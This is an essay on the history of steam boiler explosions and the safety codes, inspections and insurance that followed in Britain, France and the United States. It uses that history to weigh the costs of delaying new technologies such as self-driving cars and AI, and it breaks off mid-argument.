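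But engineers had known for decades that repeated bending opened grooves along such seams, as Marten had reported in 1872. Makers could avoid most of the bending with a butt joint, in which the edges of the plate meet without overlapping and metal strips riveted on both sides hold them together. This keeps the shell closer to a true circle, so the pressure does little to bend it. Ignorance explains why the inspector passed the boiler, but not why so many factories were still running boilers of this type in 1905, when thousands were in use.

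### From Massachusetts to a national code

Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, a five-man state board wrote the rules and published them in 1908. Many states already had boiler inspection laws, but the Massachusetts rules also specified how boilers had to be built.

Massachusetts made owners run boilers with overlapping seams at lower pressures as they aged, rather than requiring them to be scrapped at once. Cook reproduces a comparison of state rules in which Massachusetts required a safety factor of 5 for a fairly new boiler with such a seam, 6 once it was more than twenty years old, and 8 if it was second-hand. A boiler that could work at 100 psi with a factor of 5 would be limited to 83 psi with a factor of 6 and about 62 psi with a factor of 8. The lower limits made old boilers less useful to buyers and encouraged owners to replace them.

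Ohio acted after three boilers exploded at a sheet-metal works in Canton in May 1910, killing at least fifteen people. Its 1911 law required boilers to be inspected inside and out every year. From July 1912, state rules also banned makers from building boilers with overlapping seams. The law exempted locomotives and portable farm boilers, among others.

Michigan and other places wrote their own rules, so a boiler that was legal in one state might not be legal in the next. Manufacturers had to keep several sets of designs or give up some customers. Boilermakers had reason to dislike regulation, but this problem led them to want a single code. Edward Meier, who proposed it in 1911, was both ASME's president and the head of a boiler company, according to ASME. John Stevens, who had served on the Massachusetts board, led the committee that wrote the code.

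The first edition of the code was dated 1914 and came out in 1915. It had 114 small pages, according to ASME. It specified what steel to use and how the mill should test and stamp it. Any boiler shell more than 36 inches across had to have butt joints along its length. Safety valves had to be large enough to release all the steam the boiler could make without the pressure rising more than 6% above the limit. Each new boiler had to pass a hydrostatic test at one and a half times its working pressure and carry a stamp showing that the maker had followed the code.

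The code also gave a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler could work:

allowed pressure = plate strength × thickness × seam efficiency ÷ (radius × safety factor)

This is the stress formula for a cylinder, rearranged, with seam efficiency and a safety factor added. Seam efficiency is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. The safety factor for new boilers was 5, as the Manchester association had recommended. For a boiler 60 inches across, made of half-inch steel that breaks at 55,000 psi, a good butt joint with 85% efficiency gives a limit of 55,000 × 0.5 × 0.85 ÷ (30 × 5), or about 156 psi. With a single row of rivets, at 56% efficiency, the limit is only about 103 psi. Makers therefore had a reason to build better seams, because customers could get more power from the same amount of steel.

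Some manufacturers objected to any limit on pressure, and several railroad managers wanted separate rules for locomotives. John Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company.

Western boilermakers feared that eastern firms would take over the market if everyone built to the same design. California adopted the code anyway, from January 1917, after committees that included manufacturers, insurers, boiler users and unions had worked on the rules for two years. Cook writes that the leading Californian maker built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, and 30% more cheaply. This is evidence that the code did not ruin local firms, although wartime demand may explain much of the growth in sales.

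Inspectors also needed common standards. In 1919 officials from eight states, one county and six cities became the first members of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. By 1925 California required its inspectors to score at least 75% on the Board's examination. The state accepted inspections by insurance companies in place of its own if the companies' inspectors held a state certificate of competency.

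Adoption by the states took much longer. By the early 2000s, according to ASME, 49 of the 50 states had made at least some sections of the code law. Some still left out pressure vessels, which are closed tanks that hold gas or liquid under pressure but may have no fire. In 2009 the chairman of the federal Chemical Safety Board said eleven states did not require companies to follow the code for these vessels (Snow, 2009, *CSB chairman wants more states to adopt ASME pressure vessel code*).

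### An approved boiler at Morewood Lake

Even where a state had strict rules, people could make an approved boiler dangerous. In 1906 an ice company at Morewood Lake in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, bought a second-hand locomotive boiler from a sawmill and used it only during the two or three weeks a year when workers cut ice. In the spring of 1910 a state inspector examined the boiler and, after the company made changes, allowed it to run at 70 psi.

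On December 29, the first day of the harvest, around 125 men were waiting for work in and around the boiler house. The safety valve was set to open at 80 psi, but it began releasing steam when the gauge showed only 35 to 40. The engineer concluded that the valve was faulty and removed its cap. An inquest found that the gauge was wrong, probably because rust had clogged its fittings, so the valve may have been working properly. With the valve no longer controlling the pressure, the boiler exploded and killed 17 people.

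The inspector's certificate was several months old, so the engineer could not use it to decide whether to believe the gauge or the valve that morning. A second gauge might have shown him which was wrong. A rule against altering a safety valve while the boiler was under steam might also have helped. Congress had tried to keep steamboat crews away from one of their safety valves in 1852. Massachusetts tightened its rules again after the explosion.

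### When did explosions become less common?

The available national figures cover the decades before the codes much better than the decades after. Most come from Hartford Steam Boiler. The last row is Cook's estimate for a typical year.

| Year | Explosions | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 170 | 259 | 555 |
| 1886 | – | 254 | 314 |
| 1887 | 198 | 264 | 388 |
| 1888 | – | 331 | 505 |
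| 1889 | 180 | 304 | 483 |
| 1897 | 365 | – | – |
| Early 1900s | 300–400 | 400–500 | 700–800 |

These numbers include boats and locomotives, and one steamboat explosion accounts for 36 of the deaths in 1889. ASME gives 159 explosions for 1880 instead of 170. Hartford's count for 1889 treats each boiler as a separate explosion, even when several burst together. Its journal also warned that newspaper reports of casualties were often vague. *Steam* adds that many explosions went unrecorded, so some of the later increase may come from better reporting.

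Still, there is no sign that boilers became much safer before the codes. In the 1880s there were about 20 explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers. By the early 1900s there were about 350 explosions a year, which would be the same rate if there were 175,000 boilers by then, and half the rate if there were 350,000. Four decades of voluntary inspection may have kept the problem from getting worse, but they did not make explosions rare.

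Comparable national totals are hard to find for 1910 to 1940, when most of the improvement probably took place. Farm Collector says explosions in Ohio fell after the state's 1911 law and treats this as ample evidence that the law worked, but it gives no numbers. No one seems to have compared explosion rates between states that adopted the code early and those that adopted it late.

Such a comparison would be valuable, but it could exaggerate the effect of the code. If Ohio really was receiving boilers that other states had rejected, strict rules in those states made Ohio's boilers more dangerous. That would have widened the gap between them even if the country as a whole was no safer. A comparison within one state would partly avoid this problem. California's first rules, for example, exempted farm boilers, and the 1925 revision removed the exemption. If explosions on farms fell only after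 1925, while those in factories fell after 1917, the rules would be the most likely explanation.

### Electricity, welding and safer work

Electric power is the main rival explanation. A mill that bought electricity no longer needed its own boiler, so explosions could become less common without any boiler becoming safer. The rate per boiler could also fall if the small and badly kept boilers were retired first. But Fitch wrote in about 1916 that electricity had not yet seriously affected boiler insurance. Electricity is therefore a better explanation for improvements in the 1920s and later than for any before the First World War.

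Boilers were also getting bigger. Fitch reports that one boiler of 400 or 500 horsepower might replace two or three smaller ones. That left fewer boilers that could explode, but each held more energy. Large plants were also more likely to employ skilled staff. Street railways and power companies had fewer explosions than sawmills, but their insurance losses were still higher than average.

Many of the new boilers were water-tube boilers, which heat water inside narrow tubes instead of sending hot gas through tubes in a large shell of water. Stress rises with the radius, so a narrow tube can hold a high pressure with a thin wall, and a burst tube usually releases less energy than a burst shell. But water-tube boilers still had drums that could fail. In 1903, seven water-tube boilers exploded at the same time at a transit company's plant in St. Louis.

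Welding removed the row of rivet holes that weakened every seam, but it came too late to explain the first improvements. California was still introducing definitions of welding in its 1925 rules, and ASME did not allow makers to weld the main drums of power boilers until the early 1930s. The code also affected how quickly welding spread, because makers could use it only after the committee had decided how to test the joints.

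Work in general was also becoming safer. Even dangerous trades such as mining have become far safer since 1900, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. From about 1911, states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries without requiring the worker to prove negligence. Fitch expected the laws to make employers more careful. California's boiler rules came from the commission that ran its compensation system, so the effects of the two reforms are hard to separate there.

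### Inspecting locomotives

Railroads provide a better test of inspection because they kept using steam until the 1950s, long after many factories had switched to electricity. They also carried little boiler insurance. In 1911, after labor unions had campaigned for a stricter law, Congress required railroads to use safe boilers in their locomotives. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Steam Locomotive Firebox Explosion on the Gettysburg Railroad Near Gardners, Pennsylvania* (1996), Congress compromised by dropping the requirements for particular safety devices and letting the railroads inspect their own engines, under rules they filed with the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Government inspectors checked only a sample and investigated accidents.

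The law did not end explosions at once. In March 1912 a locomotive blew up in the railroad yards at San Antonio, Texas, killing 26 employees and throwing an eight-ton piece of the boiler more than 1,200 feet. But by about 1916 Fitch saw a "noticeable decrease" in locomotive explosions and thought the federal rules were probably responsible.

Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, examined the new inspection bureau's records for 1912 to 1940 because the bureau had claimed credit for the improvement. Aldrich concludes that the bureau's work sharply reduced defects in locomotives through the 1920s, partly by reducing agency problems, which arise when people act for an employer who cannot easily check what they do. For instance, a railroad's directors might want sound boilers while a local shop foreman wanted the engine back on the line. A statistical model of 1923 to 1932 supports the conclusion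 but suggests that the gains were expensive. Safety stopped improving after 1932.

This fall in defects is the strongest American evidence that inspection made boilers on land safer, because electricity can't account for it. It is less direct than the steamboat evidence because it measures defects rather than deaths, but fewer defects should mean fewer failures. It also suggests that inspection could work even when the government did only a small part of it, as long as someone independent checked the railroads' own inspectors.

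Some failures persisted until the end of the steam era. In June 1953 a locomotive exploded at Hinton, West Virginia, killing three people. The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Company in re Accident at Hinton, W. Va* (1953) attributed the explosion to low water, which had let the metal above the fire overheat. Low water caused the same kind of explosion on a tourist train in Pennsylvania in 1995, seriously burning three of the crew. Scale had blocked most of the passages leading to the water gauge. Hartford Steam Boiler insured that locomotive but had never inspected it.

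### Boiler accidents in the 1990s

The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) lists 2,612 boiler and pressure vessel incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996. Most of these were not explosions, so the totals are not directly comparable to the 300 to 400 explosions a year of the early 1900s. The Board counted any failure that resulted from faulty equipment, materials or operation, including boilers that only ran low on water. Cook's figure of 13,000 to 14,000 serious boiler accidents a year in the early 1900s is a closer comparison, although the two definitions probably differ.

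In the early 1900s, boiler explosions injured 700 to 800 people a year in the United States. In 1996, the Board reported one injury for every 27 incidents, or about 77 injuries. That is a fall of about 90%, even though the 1996 figure also covers Canada and many tanks that are not boilers. The leading causes in the five years to 1996 were low water, operator error and poor maintenance.

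## What would preventing the explosions earlier have cost?

The inspections, pressure limits and construction codes of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries all cost money, and some of them limited what an engine could do. The evidence is patchy, but it mostly goes against the cost claim, that introducing these measures sooner would have sacrificed more than it saved even if they made boilers safer. Inspection was cheap, and safety rules did not obviously hold back steam power. The claim is stronger against measures that keep a technology out of use than against measures that make it safer while it spreads.

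### The case for accepting the explosions

Steam made power much cheaper. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that the yearly cost of a horsepower of steam in the United States fell by just over 80% between the 1820s and the 1890s. Cheaper power made goods and travel cheaper, and people who can afford more food and better housing tend to live longer. The alternatives to steam also killed people, as when sailing ships sank or horses bolted.

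High pressure made the new engines more dangerous, but it also saved coal. A high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5 pounds of coal for work that took one of James Watt's low-pressure engines 12.5 pounds. Burning less coal for the same work meant sending fewer men underground to dig it. Fressoz notes that methane explosions killed 4,200 British miners between 1852 and 1879, or about 150 a year, twice the yearly toll of boiler explosions in the 1860s. A rule that kept inefficient engines in use might have led to more deaths in the mines, and nobody would have attributed them to the rule.

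Deaths from an explosion are easier to see than deaths from delay, because nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a technology had arrived sooner. Officials who are blamed for explosions but not for delays have a reason to be too cautious. Boiler owners had a reason to be too careless, since they profited from steam and seldom had to pay the victims.

### Watt and high pressure

Watt thought high-pressure steam was dangerous and unworkable. His 1769 patent covered the most efficient engine of its day. Parliament extended the patent to 1800, and high-pressure engines came into use only after it expired. If Watt held them back, the delay might show what society loses by keeping a dangerous technology off the market.

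The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine think Watt's patent did enormous harm. In Mises Daily they argue that he used it to block high-pressure engines, and that fuel efficiency hardly changed while it was in force but rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. They also claim that the patent delayed the Industrial Revolution by as much as two decades. Selgin and Turner reply in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) that this claim rests on a distorted summary of the history.

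In a later paper, *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011), Selgin and Turner attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that high-pressure engines were too risky. They suggest that Watt's patent may even have hastened the arrival of these engines, because Trevithick revived a supposedly obsolete idea to get around the patent. In *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* (2021), Bottomley uses new archival material to show that Watt and his partner were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license their engine.

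So fear of explosions probably delayed high-pressure steam more than the patent did, and the boilers of the time justified that fear. Crafts writes that reliable high-pressure engines needed big improvements in boiler design and construction. Cornish mines adopted high pressure early because coal was very expensive there. In textile mills it did not pay until after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s, some forty years after Watt's patent expired. Safer boilers might therefore have brought the benefits of high pressure sooner.

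The cost of caution also depends on how much steam was worth at the time. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that in 1800 Britain could have replaced all its stationary steam engines with water, wind and other power for about 0.2% of national income. If high-pressure engines had arrived twenty years earlier and had also been worth 0.2% of national income a year, the total gain would have been 4% of one year's income. Crafts likewise found that steam added very little to British growth before 1830 and added most in the third quarter of the nineteenth century.

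Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, thinks such estimates are too low. A count of engines in Suffolk revealed far more steam power than earlier estimates allowed for, as well as some jobs that only steam could do. If Bottomley is right, a long delay would have cost more than 4%, though it is hard to say how much more.

If Crafts has the timing right, Britain got most of the benefit of steam after 1850, when Marten and others were starting to sell inspections. In that case, the deaths of the 1820s and 1830s were not necessary for rapid growth, because steam was not yet producing much of it. Engineers did have to learn some things from boilers in use, and a harm fatalist could argue that they needed those decades to learn how to build better ones. But the Franklin Institute learned a great deal by bursting boilers in an empty quarry.

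### Did the French rules raise prices or slow invention?

In 1860, before a free trade agreement with Britain, the French government asked its boilermakers about foreign competition. They worried that British firms could make boilers 30 to 40% more cheaply. According to Fressoz, they blamed the price of coal, iron and copper, and above all the size of British workshops and their greater use of machine tools. The boilermakers did not blame French law, which still required thick plates.

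Even if this answer is right, the rule may still have been partly to blame. The French formula could require plates about twice as thick as the Manchester association's safety factor of 5 did, and doubling the iron in a boiler also doubles the harm done by expensive iron. But officials had stopped applying the thickness rule by the time they abolished it in 1865, so it may already have had little effect on the makers in 1860.

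French industrialists later claimed that the rule was slowing the country's industrialization. Fressoz thinks this unlikely, because coal cost more in France and the country was less industrialized in general. The industrialists had a better argument about quality, because the formula took account of a boiler's width and pressure but not the strength of its iron. A maker who bought better plates still had to make them just as thick. The American code of 1914 avoided this problem by including the strength of the plate and the seam in its formula.

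The French rule may also have encouraged the development of water-tube boilers, which it favoured by allowing thinner walls in narrower vessels. After 1850 the engineer Julien Belleville developed one and advertised it as explosion-proof. In the 1890s the Royal Navy chose his boilers for its cruisers. Fressoz thinks the French emphasis on safety and thickness played an important part in this. That is plausible but hard to prove, because narrow tubes withstand pressure better regardless of the law, and American makers built water-tube boilers without a national code.

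Rules can also create new dangers. In 1820 the city of London stopped a gasworks from dumping liquid waste in the Thames. The company switched to a dry purification method, which left more impurities in the gas and made it more hazardous for customers. British manufacturers used cases like this to argue that outsiders should not tell them how to run their plants. The example supports the narrower conclusion that regulators need to understand a process before they change it.

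### What a pound a year bought

By the 1860s a British owner could have a boiler inspected and insured for £1 a year. Crafts estimates that steam power in a Lancashire textile mill cost about £8 per horsepower a year in 1870. A standard estimate, which Bottomley considers too low, puts Britain's stationary steam engines at about 2 million horsepower in that year. At Crafts's rate, that much power would have cost roughly £16 million a year. Inspecting and insuring 100,000 boilers would have cost £100,000 a year, or about 0.6% of that amount. With 200,000 boilers, the highest estimate Parliament heard, the share would have been about 1.2%.

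Few owners would have gone back to a waterwheel to save 1%. Owners also had to stop work for the internal examination and pay for repairs, which could easily cost more than the inspection. But they would have needed to make many of those repairs eventually if they kept the boiler in use.

Even if inspection was affordable, we still have to ask whether it was worth the money. If the insurers were right that Britain had 80,000 boilers in the 1860s and that 64,000 went uninspected, inspecting those 64,000 at 17 shillings each would have cost about £54,000 a year. Going by the insurers' explosion rates, this might have saved between 24 and 47 lives a year, at a cost of £1,200 to £2,300 per life, or roughly 25 to 45 years' wages for a worker earning £50 a year.

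This calculation overstates the cost of saving lives because it counts no other benefit of inspection. Preventing between 16 and 32 explosions a year would also have prevented injuries, wrecked buildings and lost production. Even with no value placed on the lives saved, inspection would have paid for itself if the average explosion did between £1,700 and £3,400 of damage. Figures for the average damage are hard to find. An explosion that brought down a textile mill probably cost far more, while one that only split a boiler cost less.

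The American steamboat law of 1852 was probably a better bargain. Suppose that a hundred local inspectors each earned $2,000 a year, the most the law allowed. Together with the pay of the nine supervising inspectors, salaries nationwide would have come to about $214,000 a year, or $1.7 million over the eight years to 1860. In that time the law seems to have prevented about a thousand deaths on the western rivers alone, at a cost of $1,700 (about £350) per death prevented.

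Owners had to buy pumps and gauges as well, and lower pressure made boats slower. But travel on the western rivers still grew under the law. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply that it rose from about 1.6 billion passenger-miles a year in 1847–52 to about 2.6 billion in 1853–60. Travel might have grown faster without the law, but the added costs can't have been ruinous.

### The man with the red flag

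Britain's Red Flag Acts are a common example of safety rules that held a technology back. Under the Locomotive Act of 1865, every self-propelled road vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom walked at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles per hour in the country and two in towns.

Members of Parliament were thinking of steam traction engines that weighed up to fourteen tons, and they mentioned fatal accidents in narrow lanes. But carriage operators and railway companies had also lobbied for limits on a competitor. One member objected that an engine going through London at two miles per hour might obstruct traffic more than one going at ten.

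The same rules applied to the much lighter motor cars that appeared in the 1880s. In 1896, Parliament repealed the flag requirement and raised the speed limit to fourteen miles per hour. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, commentators have long argued that a three-decade delay deprived Britain of its early lead in automobiles.

The evidence for this claim is weaker than its popularity suggests. Keith Lindsey says in a footnote that proving it is beyond the scope of his note. Benz and Daimler introduced their petrol engines in Germany between 1882 and 1886, so the Acts could have delayed British petrol cars by little more than a decade. The Acts may have held back steam carriages more before then, but it is hard to know how many people would have bought one. A better test would compare how the British, French and German car industries grew before and after 1896,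 allowing for differences in wealth and roads.

Even without such a test, a walking-pace limit must have done some harm. Speed was much of a car's appeal, and the law took it away, whereas a mill owner whose boiler passed inspection could keep using it as before. The Acts also made a light car with good brakes follow the same flag as a fourteen-ton engine, so a maker could not earn a higher speed limit by building a safer vehicle.

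### Waiting and improving

Delaying a technology means losing all the benefits it would have brought in the meantime, while adding a safeguard means paying for it and losing the benefits of any use it discourages. The French interior minister's ban on high-pressure engines near homes was mainly a delay, since it would have kept the engines out of cities. Yearly inspection was a safeguard, because owners could keep using steam while their boilers became safer.

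Cars later became safer in the same way, while people kept driving them. American roads had 3.35 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1976 and 1.20 in 2024, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*.

Airbags are a harder case because they killed people as well as saving them. By one estimate, airbags had killed 320 people by the start of 2009, while the American road safety regulator estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Keeping airbags off the market until they were harmless would have led to far more deaths than it prevented. But this does not justify all 320 deaths, since makers reduced the danger by redesigning airbags while continuing to sell them.

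### Self-driving cars that are only slightly safer

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American institute RAND, applied the cost-of-delay argument to self-driving cars. They asked whether regulators should allow the cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers or wait until they were nearly perfect. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents two of their scenarios.

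| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Years until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars improve with use and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves report in *The Enemy of Good* that, across 500 scenarios, waiting for large safety gains never led to fewer deaths in the long term and in some cases led to more than half a million extra deaths.

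A simplified version of the model shows where these lives come from. The number of lives saved in a year is roughly

road deaths without self-driving cars × share of miles they drive × reduction in risk

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars covered 1% of miles and were 10% safer, they would save 37 lives a year. If they covered 80% of miles and were 90% safer, they would save about 27,000. Early release therefore saves lives in the model mainly because the cars start spreading and improving sooner, rather than because they are slightly safer at release. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports savings of thousands of lives over the first 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

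If releasing the cars a year later delays everything that follows by a year, about 27,000 more people eventually die. But a company that spends the year on testing might release a car that improves faster or that more people trust. The second scenario partly accounts for this by assuming that the safer cars spread in 30 years instead of 40, though it also assumes that they take 20 years longer to become nearly perfect.

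The results depend on such assumptions. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model calculates outcomes from the user's guesses about how quickly the cars will spread and improve, rather than predicting either. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right safety threshold was probably somewhere between slightly safer and nearly perfect. Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, although RAND says that neither he nor the company influenced the report.

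Neither scenario came true. Consumers could not buy a fully self-driving car in 2020. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, write that by December 2025 such vehicles were mostly in commercial fleets that operated in limited areas, and that only one company, Waymo, had published enough data for a rigorous analysis of its safety. Waymo's cars are about one-fifth as likely per mile as human drivers to be in a crash with a reported injury, according to The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. That advantage is far larger than the 10% in the early scenario.

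Limited fleets are a middle course between selling cars to everyone and keeping them off the road. In San Francisco, one early deployment began in areas with fewer crashes than average and later moved into busier, riskier ones. The cars could learn from real traffic while exposing fewer people to their mistakes.

Once self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, the case against delay is strong. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* makes this case in response to Senator Josh Hawley's call for a ban on self-driving cars. A permanent ban would give up every life the cars could save, and further testing would not end it.

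### When the argument fails

One difficulty is knowing whether a new car is 10% safer. American drivers have about one fatal outcome per 74 million miles (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). If human drivers would cause *n* deaths over some distance, chance alone will often move the count by about √*n*. To stand out clearly, a 10% improvement should be at least twice that, so 0.1*n* must be at least 2√*n*, which means *n* must be at least 400. Human drivers would cause that many deaths in about 30 billion miles.

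An 80% improvement would be detectable after fewer than half a billion miles. A regulator who demands a large margin of safety may delay release, but can check much sooner whether the cars meet it. In the earlier *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that proving a car's reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, too many to drive before release.

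Koopman and Widen also object to looking only at the total number of deaths. If a company releases a self-driving car before it is safer than human drivers, people on the road today bear extra risk so that later travellers can benefit. They quote another researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the pedestrians may reasonably object. Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, one bad update could also cause many crashes before the company withdrew it, even if the fleet's safety record had been good until then.

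The argument against delay is weakest when a new product doesn't replace something more dangerous. A robotaxi usually replaces a human driver, who might have crashed. But when a mill owner replaced a waterwheel with a steam engine, the workers faced a new danger of explosion. Cheaper power might still have justified the change, but delaying it would not have left workers exposed to explosions.

Whether delaying a chatbot would lead to deaths depends on how it is used. Someone who talks to one for company in the evening might otherwise have read a book or called a friend, so making that person wait for a safer version would probably not lead to deaths. Someone who asks about chest pain and has no doctor might be worse off without it. The harm from delay therefore has to be worked out for each use, even when the same model serves both, rather than by adding up all the benefits of AI and setting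 them against any safeguard. The lives that robotaxis save are no reason to skip a safety test on a companion chatbot, because the test would not keep any robotaxis off the road.

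## Do safety rules come only after disasters?

A safeguard can be cheap and well understood and still go unused because nobody with the power to require it will act. The inaction claim is that societies act only after people die, and the history of boilers supports it only in part. Congress passed its first steamboat law three months after the Moselle exploded, and Massachusetts passed its boiler law two years after the Grover disaster. But in Britain the death toll rose for decades without leading to an inspection law, while France made rules before any of its own steam engines had caused an accident.

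### Intolerable to whom?

The historian Oliver MacDonagh developed a detailed version of the idea in the 1950s to explain how British government grew, not to excuse deaths. His main example was the laws protecting emigrants on passenger ships. In his model, somebody exposes a social evil, the public finds it intolerable, and Parliament passes a law. The law usually proves weak, so Parliament appoints inspectors to enforce it. The inspectors discover how much the law leaves out and press for stronger powers, until regulation becomes a permanent job for experts.

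The American steamboat laws follow this pattern closely, with a weak law in 1838, salaried inspectors in 1852 and a stronger inspectorate in 1871. Bartrip tested the model on British boilers on land, where it fails at the first step. MacDonagh thought his model applied best to the years 1825 to 1875, when boiler explosions became a serious problem. By the 1850s they were killing more people than accidents in all the textile factories that Parliament regulated. MacDonagh had used the Factory Act of 1844 as a prime example of reform driven by intolerable conditions. The chairman of the 1870 select committee, who helped run Fairbairn's association and had no reason to exaggerate, called the explosions a "national calamity".

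Parliament did not pass a boiler law until 1882, and the law required only reports and inquiries. Explosions killed 37 people that year, about half the yearly average of the 1860s.

Defending the model by saying that boiler deaths never became intolerable makes it impossible to test, as the historian Jenifer Hart pointed out, because "intolerable" then means only "whatever led to reform". Testing it requires choosing a threshold in advance, such as a number of deaths per year. If deaths in textile factories crossed that threshold, so did deaths from boilers. In any case, Parliament passed its first safety laws for mines and textile factories without knowing how many people were dying in them.

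Predictions about AI can be circular in the same way. If a fatal accident leads to no new law, someone who believes that disasters bring reform can always say the accident wasn't bad enough.

### Why Britain did not legislate

Fairbairn's association and the insurers wanted to keep government inspectors out, but the government was also slow to act. In 1864 Fairbairn feared a law was coming, so he offered the Home Office his own inspectors in return for a yearly grant and a fee for each visit. Officials showed some interest and then let the offer lapse. Two years later, an engineer the government had sent to a wrecked textile mill recommended compulsory inspection by private bodies under official supervision. The Home Office found his suggestions "practical and valuable", and the Home Secretary favoured a bill, but nothing happened until three ordinary members of Parliament introduced one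 in 1869.

Neither the Board of Trade nor the Home Office wanted responsibility for boilers on land. The Board already investigated railway and shipping accidents, but it argued that these boilers were a police matter and belonged to the Home Office. The Home Office pressed the Board to take them. Inquests seldom helped, because the usual verdict of accidental death ended the inquiry.

In 1855 officials told a coroner that large companies would probably prevent accidents if they could, because accidents were expensive. Mine owners made the same argument, and Parliament regulated mines anyway. Bartrip thinks boilers were different because no powerful group consistently wanted a law. The victims were spread over many industries, so no single trade union treated boiler explosions as its own problem. When the unions did take up the issue in 1875, they wanted certificates of competence for boiler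 attendants more than inspections. Even the witnesses who wanted compulsory inspection in 1870 disagreed about who should run it.

Private inspection also reduced the pressure on the government to act, so this early but partial safeguard may have delayed a more complete one. Bartrip concludes that the Manchester association almost certainly delayed state intervention, even though its members' boilers had a good safety record.

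Disasters did have some influence. An explosion at Batley killed sixteen people shortly before Parliament took up the bill that became the 1882 Act, and a local MP asked the Home Secretary to consider legislation. But a similar bill was already before the House of Commons, so the explosion may only have sped up legislation.

### How France acted first

France had only about two hundred steam engines when it issued its boiler ordinance in 1823, which Fressoz thinks made regulation easier. Britain already had thousands of boilers when Parliament rejected a bill on steamboat boilers in 1817. Making owners rebuild them would have been impractical, while exempting old boilers would have given their owners an unfair advantage over anyone who bought a new one. Massachusetts later dealt with this problem by requiring old boilers to run at lower pressures, but writing the rules before people have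 bought the machines is simpler.

France also had a political reason to act. Steam engines and gasworks were arriving in Paris, and wealthy residents feared for their safety and the value of their homes. Industrialists wanted to stay in the city because moving goods by road was expensive. The government asked the Academy of Sciences for standards that might settle the dispute. In Britain, people who lived near a boiler seldom had as much influence as these wealthy Parisians.

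Gas lighting provides a second comparison. Some early British gasworks stored gas in old beer barrels or enormous sacks, while the first gasworks in Paris had to meet safety standards. In 1872, seven years after an exploding gas tank killed 12 people, London set up a board to oversee gas safety. According to Fressoz, the board adopted practices that France had introduced half a century earlier.

France is only a partial counterexample to the inaction claim, because its government had learned from deadly explosions in Britain and the United States. Its example still refutes the idea that every country must go through its own disasters. Learning from another country's mistakes may be harder with AI, since a company can release the same system in many countries on the same day.

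But an early rule is not necessarily an effective one, and many French owners ignored theirs.

### Rules that make a danger acceptable

In his book *Happy Apocalypse*, Fressoz argues more broadly that people in the early industrial age knew about the dangers of new technologies and debated them, and that safety rules helped to overcome their objections as well as to protect them. If he is right, ignorance explains even fewer of the deaths, and a new rule is not always a victory for the people who demanded it.

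His best example is a gas tank that the engineer Antoine Pauwels built in central Paris in 1822. It was ten times the size of the tanks in London. Neighbours campaigned against it, with support from several members of the Academy, but the previous government had authorized it, and tearing it down would have meant paying Pauwels a large sum. The government instead required monitoring devices, guide rods and materials that would not burn. These rules made the tank safer, but they applied to the whole country, so they also gave legal approval to large gas tanks in other cities.

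This argument seems to apply less well to Britain. Britain had no rules for boilers in 1870, yet a witness told Parliament that year that there were boilers under the pavements of busy streets and in the kitchens of large hotels. Owners evidently did not need a safety standard to make the public tolerate them. Standards may have mattered more in Paris, where neighbours who objected to a boiler had a real chance of winning.

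Whether a rule legitimizes a danger or reduces it also depends on what would have happened without it. The ordinance that replaced the minister's ban on high-pressure engines near homes exposed more Parisians to explosions if the ban would otherwise have lasted, but it may have protected them if owners would have ignored the ban.

French enginemen complained instead that the locked valve and the melting discs treated the worker as the main source of danger. One steamboat mechanic described following his captain's orders to carry out manoeuvres he knew were dangerous. He wanted the right to refuse such orders, which a formula for boiler thickness could not give him.

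### Would more accidents make AI safer?

Some people, like the unnamed executive in Stuart Russell's story, expect a disaster to lead to strict rules for AI. A few philosophers have gone further and asked whether preventing early disasters could make things worse.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk. It will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her is a mistake. Their argument about AI has four premises:

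1. Certain failure: AI will fail seriously at some point. They suggest counting any event that is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Comparison: with safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
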